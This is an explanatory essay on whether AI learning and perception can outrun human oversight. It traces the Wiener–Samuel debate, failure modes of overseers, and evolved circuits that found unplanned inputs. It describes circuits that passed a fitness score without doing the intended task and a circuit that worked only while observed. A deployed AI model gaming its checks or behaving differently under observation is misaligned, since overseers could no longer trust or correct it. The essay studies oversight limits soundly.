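# Whether AI perception and autonomy create knowledge beyond human oversight

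## What it means for a machine to know something people cannot supervise

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a person, a group, or a weaker AI system that judges a stronger one and can correct or stop it. Oversight becomes hard when a system has learned things that its makers never told it and that its overseers cannot easily check. Researchers have disagreed since 1960 about whether people can supervise such machines, partly because different writers use ordinary words such as "know", "understand" and "oversee" differently.

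### How a machine learns

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, while most current AI systems learn theirs from examples through a method called deep learning. A neural network consists of many small processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with roughly random weights. Developers feed in an example and measure how far the output is from the target, and an algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned.

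Nobody picks the features that a neural network comes to rely on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. A developer can print every weight and still not be able to tell from the list what the network recognises.

The large models behind chatbots first go through this process on huge amounts of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months. Developers then refine them, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a reward or a penalty. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Either way, the reward scores the result and doesn't specify how to reach it, so a model can arrive at a method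 that nobody on the development team has thought of.

### Perceiving and acting

A machine perceives when a sensor turns an event in the world into an internal signal. Cariani (1998) described perception as one part of a loop. Sensors determine which distinctions a device can make. A coordinating part links what the device senses to an action, either by simple reflex or through an internal model that draws on past experience. Motors or other effectors carry out the action, which changes the surroundings, and the sensors register the change. Learning adds a second loop, which evaluates how well the device did and adjusts the links. The more a device's behaviour depends on its accumulated history, the less an outside observer can predict from its present inputs what it will do next.

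Acting is also a way of finding things out, because every action tests an expectation. Chai and Railton (2025) make this link central to their account of agents in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They describe agents by how far a system can represent its surroundings, pursue goals, form expectations, decide, plan, and learn, all without outside control. Their example of a modest agent is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering around it. The manufacturer could not have supplied that map, but the owner can check it by looking at the room. Information can therefore be new to a system's makers and still be open to human supervision.

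### Knowledge defined by use

The vacuum cleaner's map counts as knowledge in the thin sense that the system stores it and reliably uses it to predict or act. A floor plan that sat in its memory and never affected its route would not count. The computer scientist Allen Newell, quoted in *Knowledge as Code* (2026), similarly wanted in 1981 to define knowledge "entirely functionally, in terms of what it does, not structurally". He was stricter in one respect, because he held that a data structure only represents knowledge, and that the knowledge itself belongs to the agent whose behaviour it explains. An international standard from 2022, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), also treats knowledge as information organised for systematic use towards a goal, and specifies that the term does not imply an act of understanding.

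This definition leaves open whether machines have beliefs, but it can be tested, because the same information should show up across different uses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment scores higher. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used one group of answers to infer a single number per case, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder do not address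 whether the models truly believe anything, and their test covers only yes-or-no unknowns.

There are two objections to defining a machine's knowledge by how it uses information, and the second is stronger. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems lack the internal machinery for verifying claims and maintaining beliefs, even when their answers are accurate. That may be true, but the definition does not require such machinery. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context, partly because models tend to respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. If the information appears or disappears depending on how a prompt is worded, the system does not use it reliably. Anyone who says that a model knows something therefore needs to specify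 the range of situations in which it does.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring its operation and intervening when necessary. It adds that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. In practice, the overseer must be able to see what the system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct it in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also requires the overseer to have self-control and fitting intentions. Those matter a great deal in a control room, but an overseer who has both can still be unable to supervise what the machine knows.

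A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that a system can have some of the three abilities without the others. According to the official preliminary findings, recounted in Wheeler's *Autonomy*, an Uber test car driving itself with a safety driver on board detected a pedestrian six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, which she was pushing. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. It could not make the car do so, because Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically, and the company had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. Even if the software's conclusion had been displayed perfectly, the safety driver would have had only about one second to respond. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an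 organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

Wheeler argues that such cases pose a dilemma. If a car must consult a person before it classifies or acts, it is hardly autonomous and loses the benefits of autonomy. Otherwise, people bear risks that they can no longer prevent case by case.

### Four ways oversight can fail

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps to separate the causes of failure. A drone steers with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A human operator receives both feeds. The actual size and shape of nearby objects are latent, meaning that both the drone and the operator have to infer them from the readings. If the drone were approaching a thin cable, a failure could have different causes depending on the circumstances.

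**The operator lacks the data.** If the radio link carries only the camera picture, and the cable is too thin to show up in it, the operator has no evidence of the cable. A better link or instrument solves this. Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as a historical parallel. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846.

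**The operator has the data but cannot interpret them.** In the case Friedl and colleagues describe, the drone and its operator receive the same laser points, but the operator sees only a meaningless scatter, while the drone may have a far better idea of what lies ahead. Sending more points would not help. Software that turns them into a picture of surfaces would, but the operator would then depend on that software, and somebody else would have to vouch for it.

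**The operator could interpret the scans, but not in time or in such volume.** Suppose a careful reading of one scan takes a minute with the new software. A drone flying at ten metres a second covers 600 metres in that time, and an operator with fifty drones has even less time for each scan. In programming, Lumbroso (2026) notes a similar problem in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*: several coding agents ask a person to approve or deny a command with no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available. Slower forms of supervision are less affected. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers study many past decisions and retrain or redesign the system. Reviewing recorded flights would come too late to stop the drone from hitting the cable, but it could help developers prevent later collisions.

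**The operator lacks the concepts.** The drone swerves where the operator sees nothing wrong, because its network has grouped together certain patterns of laser points that preceded collisions in training, and no human category matches the group. Even with unlimited time and a clear picture, the operator could inspect every point without discovering what the patterns have in common. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that such a concept lay behind a move that surprised experts in 2016, the 37th in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. An unfamiliar category may also be a defect, and an operator who lacks the concept has trouble telling whether it is a discovery or a mistake. Wheeler describes a network that correctly recognised pictures of cars but misclassified them after researchers altered a few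 details too small for the eye to notice.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in ordinary words might convey any idea, but they argue that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to think or communicate with. If so, missing concepts are partly a problem of too little time, and not an entirely separate one. The problem can also be temporary. They cite four leading chess grandmasters who learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. But world-class players are unusually well placed to learn such concepts, and the result does not establish that an ordinary overseer could learn what a machine has found in a less orderly field than chess.

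### Knowing, understanding and checking

The drone now reports a cable forty metres ahead. If a long run of such reports has proved correct, the operator can reasonably claim to know that the cable is there. Understanding the report means knowing which readings indicate a cable and why. Checking it requires a procedure that would show if the report were false, such as sending a second drone with a different sensor. A person can know, understand or check a result without being able to do the other two. For example, someone can check a computer's factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors by hand, without knowing how the computer found them. A meteorologist may understand a storm model thoroughly but still have to wait a day to check its forecast for tomorrow.

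Approval is a weak form of oversight because, as Lumbroso points out, a person who understands nothing about an output can still approve it. Lumbroso grades the reasons behind a machine's decisions by what an overseer can do with them. A legible reason is one the overseer can read. A contestable reason also includes what would overturn it, and a verifiable one can be compared with what the system actually does. In one episode, Lumbroso had AI systems build a whole mobile application and never needed to read its programming language. Lumbroso could test whether each function worked, but could only read and challenge the reasons for the technical choices. This is one practitioner's account, offered as an illustration, and it fits the common situation of a client and a builder fairly well.

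Explanations can make oversight worse if they only give people the feeling of understanding. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work by Kim and colleagues, sources people could check or inconsistencies they could notice helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

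A knowledge gap exists where overseers neither know what a system knows nor can readily check it. Friedl and colleagues imagine a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct, and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Nobody can tell from the training record whether the system learned to predict which code is correct or what the engineer would say. A dependable check closes the gap even if nobody understands the result, which is why so much research on oversight looks for checks.

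### Two senses of epistemic autonomy

"Epistemic" means "related to knowledge", and writers use "epistemic autonomy" for two different things. Cariani uses it for the degree to which a device, rather than its designer, determines which features of the world the device can detect. By this measure, a drone with a fixed camera and lidar has little epistemic autonomy, however much it learns from their readings, while a drone that could build itself a new sensor would have more.

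The other sense concerns people's ability to form and check beliefs by their own judgement. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, a collaboration with the University of Glasgow, studies how everyone's reliance on doctors, mechanics and other experts fits with governing one's own thinking. Its leader, Levy, is sceptical of the traditional ideal. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) calls the label misleading at best, because thinking well consists largely in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say.

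An overseer can therefore rely on a machine without giving up judgement, depending on how they treat its output. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI's output together with all the other evidence, rather than let the output of a sufficiently reliable AI replace their own reasons. Lange argues that this keeps people engaged and slows the loss of their expertise, but admits that it is demanding in practice. It will be especially demanding for an operator who reads fifty feeds at once.

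The two kinds of autonomy can vary separately. A driver who follows a satellite navigator into a river has surrendered judgement to a device that does not control its own sensors. Laboratory staff, on the other hand, might test a machine that builds its own sensors thoroughly enough that they don't surrender any judgement to it.

Whether AI perception and autonomy create knowledge beyond human oversight is thus three questions. The first is whether there is a gap, meaning that AI systems know things their overseers neither know nor can readily check. The second is whether, if there is, people can still supervise the systems through better instruments, better checks or help from other machines. The third is whether the gap is dangerous. Answering one question does not settle the others. AlphaGo's 37th move puzzled the best players in the world and harmed nobody, while the car in Tempe killed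 a woman whom any attentive driver could have recognised as a pedestrian.

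## Wiener, Samuel and the first learning machines, 1950–1964

The idea that people might not know what their machines had learned is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. He remarked that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing did not treat this ignorance as a danger. He thought intelligent behaviour had to depart a little from the strict discipline of calculation, without becoming random or running in pointless loops.

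### How the checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a program playing checkers (draughts) in 1952 and a version that learned by 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained why the program could not work out the perfect move. A full search would involve about 10^40 choices, and a machine that examined three every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further when a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached and then worked backwards, assuming that the machine would always pick the highest-scoring move and its opponent the lowest-scoring one.

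The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number describing a feature of the board, such as how many kings a side has in the centre or how many squares its pieces can move to. Each w is a weight. A large weight makes a feature count for more, and a negative weight makes it count against the side that has it. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38.

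The program learned by changing the weights. Suppose it scored a position at 10 and, a move later, its search ahead gave 25. The first score was too low, so the features that counted in the position's favour probably deserved more weight. The program tracked how well each feature matched such errors and set the weights accordingly. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another replaced it.

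The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's when Alpha proved better. If Alpha kept losing, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero so that it would move away from weights that weren't working. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, the program could play better than he did.

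Samuel fixed one sign by hand, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. With that sign reversed, the program played give-away checkers, and learning only made it better at giving pieces away. The program could change the other signs. In a second series of tests, it had identified many of them as initially wrong after 13 or 14 games, and so had come to use information about checkers that Samuel had not supplied.

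The knowledge gap was nevertheless small. Samuel could print the weights, and after 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments he published the 12 largest. The largest was for a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre, and the second largest was for kings in the centre. Each feature had a name and a definition. Samuel could test the weights by playing against the program or by comparing its choices with those of checkers masters, and he could restore earlier settings by hand.

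### Wiener's argument from time

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew a larger lesson from such programs. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He began by rejecting the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with a machine they have made.

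Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand any machine they can build "sooner or later", but he worried that understanding might take longer than the machine takes to finish its task, or even generations. A machine could create this problem by working faster than its operators, even if it were no more intelligent. Criticism that arrives after the task is complete is too late to prevent harm, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before braking.

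Learning makes the delay worse. A designer who wrote every rule can follow each stage of the machine's reasoning, but may not know which rules are in force once the machine starts revising them. Wiener wrote that designers and operators lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and of what many of its operations are for. This makes it harder for them to foresee harm in time to prevent it.

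Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough if the operator has no information about when to do it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who, unlike a paralysed patient, may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no sense of where his limbs are. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could have stopped production on any day but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have.

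Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene effectively once a machine has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He was thinking of nuclear war. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice national survival to win on points if the game's rules did not match what the country wanted.

Samuel's checkers program is weak evidence for Wiener's claim that machines able to beat their programmers "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. Even if the program beat him, Samuel could still stop it, read its weights and change them. The argument from time does not depend on whether a machine can beat its programmer.

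### What a reviewer can catch

Wiener gave no figures for this argument, but suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a reviewer can check 20 an hour. Working in order, the reviewer needs 50 hours to reach a decision made at the end of the first hour, and 400 hours to reach one made at the end of the eighth. The reviewer eventually checks every decision, as Wiener allowed, but the delay grows for as long as the machine runs.

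The reviewer could check a random sample instead. If one decision in a hundred is faulty, the reviewer must check 100 on average to find a faulty one, which takes five hours. By then the machine has made 5,000 decisions, about 50 of them faulty. If one in a thousand is faulty, finding one takes 50 hours on average, and the machine makes 50,000 decisions in that time, again about 50 of them faulty. The average number of faults before the first discovery therefore depends on how many times faster the machine works than the reviewer, not on the fault rate.

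This assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault on sight. A reviewer who recognises only half of them will let about 100 faulty decisions through before finding one, and one who cannot recognise the fault at all will not find it in a sample of any size. Not understanding the decisions therefore multiplies the effect of having too little time to review them.

Whether 50 faults are tolerable depends on the task. A factory can tolerate 50 bad bottles, but even one mistaken missile launch would be unacceptable. Fifty reviewers could keep pace with the machine if each decision could be judged separately. A filter that picked out suspicious cases would also help if somebody could vouch for it. Making the machine wait for approval would work too, but it would then make only 20 decisions an hour.

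Samuel's program already worked too fast for him to follow. It took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position on 16 features, so it could score at most 4,000 positions in a typical 30-second turn. A person spending a minute on each would need almost three days to retrace the scoring behind a single move. Nobody had to, because the opponent could take time to study the move itself and the worst possible outcome was a lost game.

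### Samuel's reply

The press treated Wiener as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in "Refutation", published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argues that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

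Samuel was right if "put in" means that a machine's behaviour follows from its program and the data it receives, and Wiener could have agreed. But people can put in premises without knowing what follows from them. Anyone who writes down the rules of checkers has, in a sense, put in the perfect strategy, which nobody in 1960 knew. Samuel's 1959 paper described the correct signs and weights of his features as "unknown and unspecified". When the program played against people, their moves also shaped its weights, so the programmer did not supply everything that went in.

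Much of Samuel's point holds. People chose the goal, the learning rule and the list of features, and they remain responsible for those choices. The give-away version shows how much depends on the goal. But the phrase "subsidiary intentions" blurs the difference between choosing a goal and knowing what the program has learned in pursuing it. The program may derive a preference for holding the centre from an instruction to win pieces without the programmer knowing.

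Samuel developed a better argument after the exchange. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964) reported Samuel's reasons in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing until somebody has shown it how to proceed, so human understanding has to come first, and control grows along with it. He added that the checkers program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, not because it used information that people could not have. This reasonably answers anyone who finds the machine mysterious, but it also grants Wiener's premise, because an overseer who needs years to repeat an analysis cannot check it in time.

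The claim that understanding comes first also depended on how Samuel had built his program. In his 1959 paper, he described two approaches to machine learning. One trained a randomly connected network through reward and punishment, and the other used a highly organised program designed to learn only certain things. Samuel chose the organised program because it was far more efficient, but it required a person to supply the basic features. He admitted that he had been unable to define some concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, and that he had no satisfactory way to make the program generate its own features.

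Training a network requires much less understanding of the task. Samuel acknowledged in 1964 that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Modern neural networks, including those that later mastered Go and chess, are not replicas of the brain, but they find their own features. Samuel's assurance that somebody must have understood the method first therefore does not apply to them.

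Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In comments drafted in March 1981 on an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster are fair evidence about the computers of that period, but weaker evidence about fast learning machines in charge of irreversible actions. Samuel noted in the same comments that even the automatic factory had not fully arrived.

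### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener returned to the dispute in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that "in one sense" the designer had built in the program's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty in beating the program. This argument is doubtful, because a person can know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still lose to it if it calculates further. The wrong signs in Samuel's tests are better evidence that he had not foreseen all the program's habits.

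The defeats were also less impressive than they sounded. Wiener reported that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice, although Burck wrote in 1964 that the program now beat him consistently. A few years later, Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that an improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

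The book also explains more fully why late information is dangerous. People usually pursue a goal by comparing intermediate results with what they expected, and can turn back if something looks wrong. They lose that chance with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle for taking over. The safety driver in Tempe had equivalent controls, but they did not prevent the crash.

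Fail-safe devices were a popular answer at the time. Wiener accepted them for dangers that engineers already understood, such as a pump that should empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down. He thought they had very little value against a danger nobody had recognised, since no one would know which failure to make safe.

Wiener preferred to involve people before the machine had finished. A translation program could offer several versions of each sentence and leave the choice to an expert linguist, who would also teach it through exercises. A medical program could pick out signs relevant to a diagnosis and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Wiener expected the linguist to get through considerably more work with the machine than without it. The linguist would still set the pace, however, so the method suits translation but not tasks in which the machine has to act faster than anyone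 can read.

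## Machines that built their own sensors, 1958–2002

Arthur Samuel's checkers program could change the weights of its features, but it could only choose among the 38 he had given it. In the same years, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask was experimenting with devices that had no fixed list of inputs. An overseer of such a device might record every signal that the designers feed in and still not know what the device is responding to.

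### Pask's electrochemical ear

Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, which contains dissolved iron, and connected them to a source that supplied a limited current. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, explain that threads of solid iron tended to form where the current was strongest. The threads conducted electricity better than the solution, so they attracted more current. Threads that carried no current dissolved. The threads competed for the limited current and over time could settle into a stable network.

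The network had a simple kind of memory. If Pask redistributed the current among the electrodes, a new network slowly began to replace the old one. When he restored the original distribution, the old network tended to grow back, and the longer it had been stable, the faster it returned.

To train the device, Pask connected some of the electrodes to an output and increased the current when he liked the result. The extra current allowed more growth but did not determine its shape. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affect how the threads form, so a network could come to depend on any of them if doing so brought more current.

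Pask's friend Stafford Beer, who worked on cybernetics for a steel company, recalled a night in 1956 or 1957 when the two men cut pieces out of the threads and watched them regrow. For a harder test, they tried to see whether the cell could learn to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask, watching the cell, said, "It's growing an ear." In 1958 he described further experiments in which a network learned to respond to a tone of 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. According to Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, the training took about half a day. Pask also grew networks that responded to magnetism and to differences in acidity.

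The evidence for this is thin. Beer published his recollection in 2001 and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the cell. Bird and Di Paolo lack clear details of the experiments and know of no independent replication. The microphone is a further problem because it is itself a sound sensor, and they do not explain in their chapter how its signal reached the dish. The mechanism is plausible, since sound shakes a liquid, but later experiments with electronic circuits are much better documented.

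In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) argued that anyone who wants to use a network's capacity to organise itself must study it as a naturalist would. He did not expect to understand such a device by taking it apart. An overseer who follows this approach supervises the device through long acquaintance, much as an animal trainer supervises a dog. The overseer can learn how the device usually behaves, but has little warning of what it will do in conditions they have never seen.

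### A chip that told two tones apart without a clock

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex worked with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit meant to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kilohertz (kHz, 1,000 cycles per second) and 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. With a clock, the circuit could easily have told the tones apart by timing each cycle, but Thompson gave it no clock and no components outside the chip. Each of the 100 cells he used passes on a signal in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

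He left the circuit's design to a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. Each circuit was described by a string of 1,800 bits, which specified how the cells behaved and connected. The computer began with 50 random strings and loaded each in turn onto the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then kept the best string and produced 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering existing strings, with high scorers more likely to be used.

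No circuit in the first generation could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks to run, while Thompson worked on another project.

Digital designers use such cells as on-off switches. The scoring did not require this, and the winning circuit relied on continuous electrical behaviour that designers normally try to suppress. To find which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at constant values without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 had to remain active, and some of those had no wired path to the output. One cell's own result was not routed anywhere, yet fixing its value severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these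 cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

He could still check the circuit easily by playing the tones and watching the output, but the results applied only to the conditions of the test. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the search, but began to make errors when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best string onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another string in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

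Thompson's circuit acquired a way of measuring time that nobody had provided, but it did not gain access to a new kind of event, because Thompson had chosen the one signal that entered the chip.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell went further by accident. He had built what he called an evolvable motherboard, a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. Bird and Layzell describe how he used it with ten transistors to search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which stores and releases charge, but Layzell wanted one that worked without capacitors.

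A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. The score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average strength of the output and f its average frequency over 20 readings, taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest frequency reading to the highest, f_min / f_max, equals 1 for a steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target frequency and shrinks equally on either side. The constant k converts frequency into volts, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts, so the frequency part of the score can add at most 3.

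Suppose the readings average 24 kHz and range from 23 to 25 kHz. The ratio of lowest to highest is 0.92, the average frequency contributes 2.88, and their product is about 2.65 out of a possible 3. The formula gives this score whether the circuit generates the signal or picks it up from somewhere else.

Layzell ran the search 20 times. Ten runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts, which made them the first circuits evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The 20 readings used for scoring covered only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough in that time to pass for an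 oscillation.

A radio receiver needs an aerial, and these circuits used the motherboard's copper tracks, which were connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. When someone's hand came near, the output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose, and it fell again if the person touched earth. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, an article for artists by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, accidentally credited the experimenters with making the aerial, and the journal later printed a correction crediting the circuits.

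Layzell had anticipated one stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, and the 60 Hz limit in the formula stopped circuits from earning frequency points for it. The limit did nothing about interference he had not anticipated, which is the weakness Wiener saw in fail-safe devices.

Bird and Layzell conclude that the radio determined its own knowledge of the world. If knowledge is defined by use, this overstates what the circuit did, because it passed on the radio waves from the computers in place of the signal it should have generated and did not use them to detect anything about the computers. Pask's ear is a better example of knowledge, if it worked as he reported, because it distinguished one tone from another. But the radio provides stronger evidence that a search can give a device an input its designer did not know existed.

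### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. The oscilloscope had become part of the circuit because a little current could flow through it to earth. He confirmed this with a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with an ordinary resistor, and the simulated circuit worked. The real circuits worked only while they were being observed, so an overseer could not make the usual assumption that observing a system leaves it unchanged.

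Some of the successful oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances that got through. If Layzell loaded the same design again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if he set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced.

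The researchers could not establish exactly how the ten successful oscillators worked, even though they had a complete list of the components and switch settings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the hardware did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but the researchers could measure only the connections in and out of them.

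### Cariani's theory of adaptive sensing

Cariani had already worked out a theory that fits these devices. Most learning machines, including Samuel's program, change only how they respond to fixed sensors. A machine with adaptive sensors can also change what its internal signals refer to in the world, which gives it some epistemic autonomy. Bird and colleagues compare a machine's elementary signals to the letters of an alphabet. In this analogy, building a sensor adds a letter, whereas a machine with fixed sensors can learn new words using only the letters it has.

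Cariani describes four ways to gain new kinds of sensing:

- **Prosthesis** places a new device in front of an existing sensor. A Geiger counter turns radiation, which people cannot sense, into clicks that they can hear.
- **Active measurement** uses movement to obtain information that passive observation would miss, as when a child pokes an object to see whether it moves.
- **New sensor construction** adds a sensor that did not exist before. The immune system does this when it produces varied antibodies and multiplies those that bind best to an invader. Cariani counted Pask's device as apparently the only artificial example up to 1998.
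- **Internalized sensing** brings a rich copy of the surroundings inside the device, which then forms internal detectors for whatever aspects of the copy prove useful. In Pask's dish, the liquid carried outside vibrations to the threads.

The first two leave the original sensors unchanged, which also makes them easier to supervise. An overseer can see a robot pick up a Geiger counter or poke a box, whereas the motherboard came to act as an aerial without anyone seeing it happen.

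### Two classes that two features cannot separate

To show what a new sensor can add, Cariani imagined a machine sorting the letters A and B by two measured features. The letters are so mixed that no straight line can separate them. A third feature, whether the letter is plain or outlined, makes the task easy. Four items are enough to reproduce the problem:

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (outlined) |
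|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A straight-line rule compares a weighted sum of the features, like Samuel's score, with a threshold c. With weights w₁ and w₂, the two As score 0 and w₁ + w₂, and the two Bs score w₂ and w₁, so each pair totals w₁ + w₂. If both As were above the threshold and both Bs below it, the As' total would be more than 2c and the Bs' total less than 2c. The totals are equal, so no choice of weights works, and the same argument applies with the Bs above and the As below. With the third feature, the rule can call an item B if feature 3 is above ½.

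The machine could separate the As from the Bs without a new sensor by subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 and squaring the result, which gives 0 for both As and 1 for both Bs. The two features already contain the necessary information, but in a form that a straight-line rule cannot use.

If one A and one B both measure 0 on features 1 and 2, any calculation on those two numbers must give the same answer for both letters. Only a new measurement can tell them apart. Cariani was describing this situation when he wrote that no amount of computation could correct the problem. Learning better features can therefore replace a new sensor only when the existing data contain the distinction.

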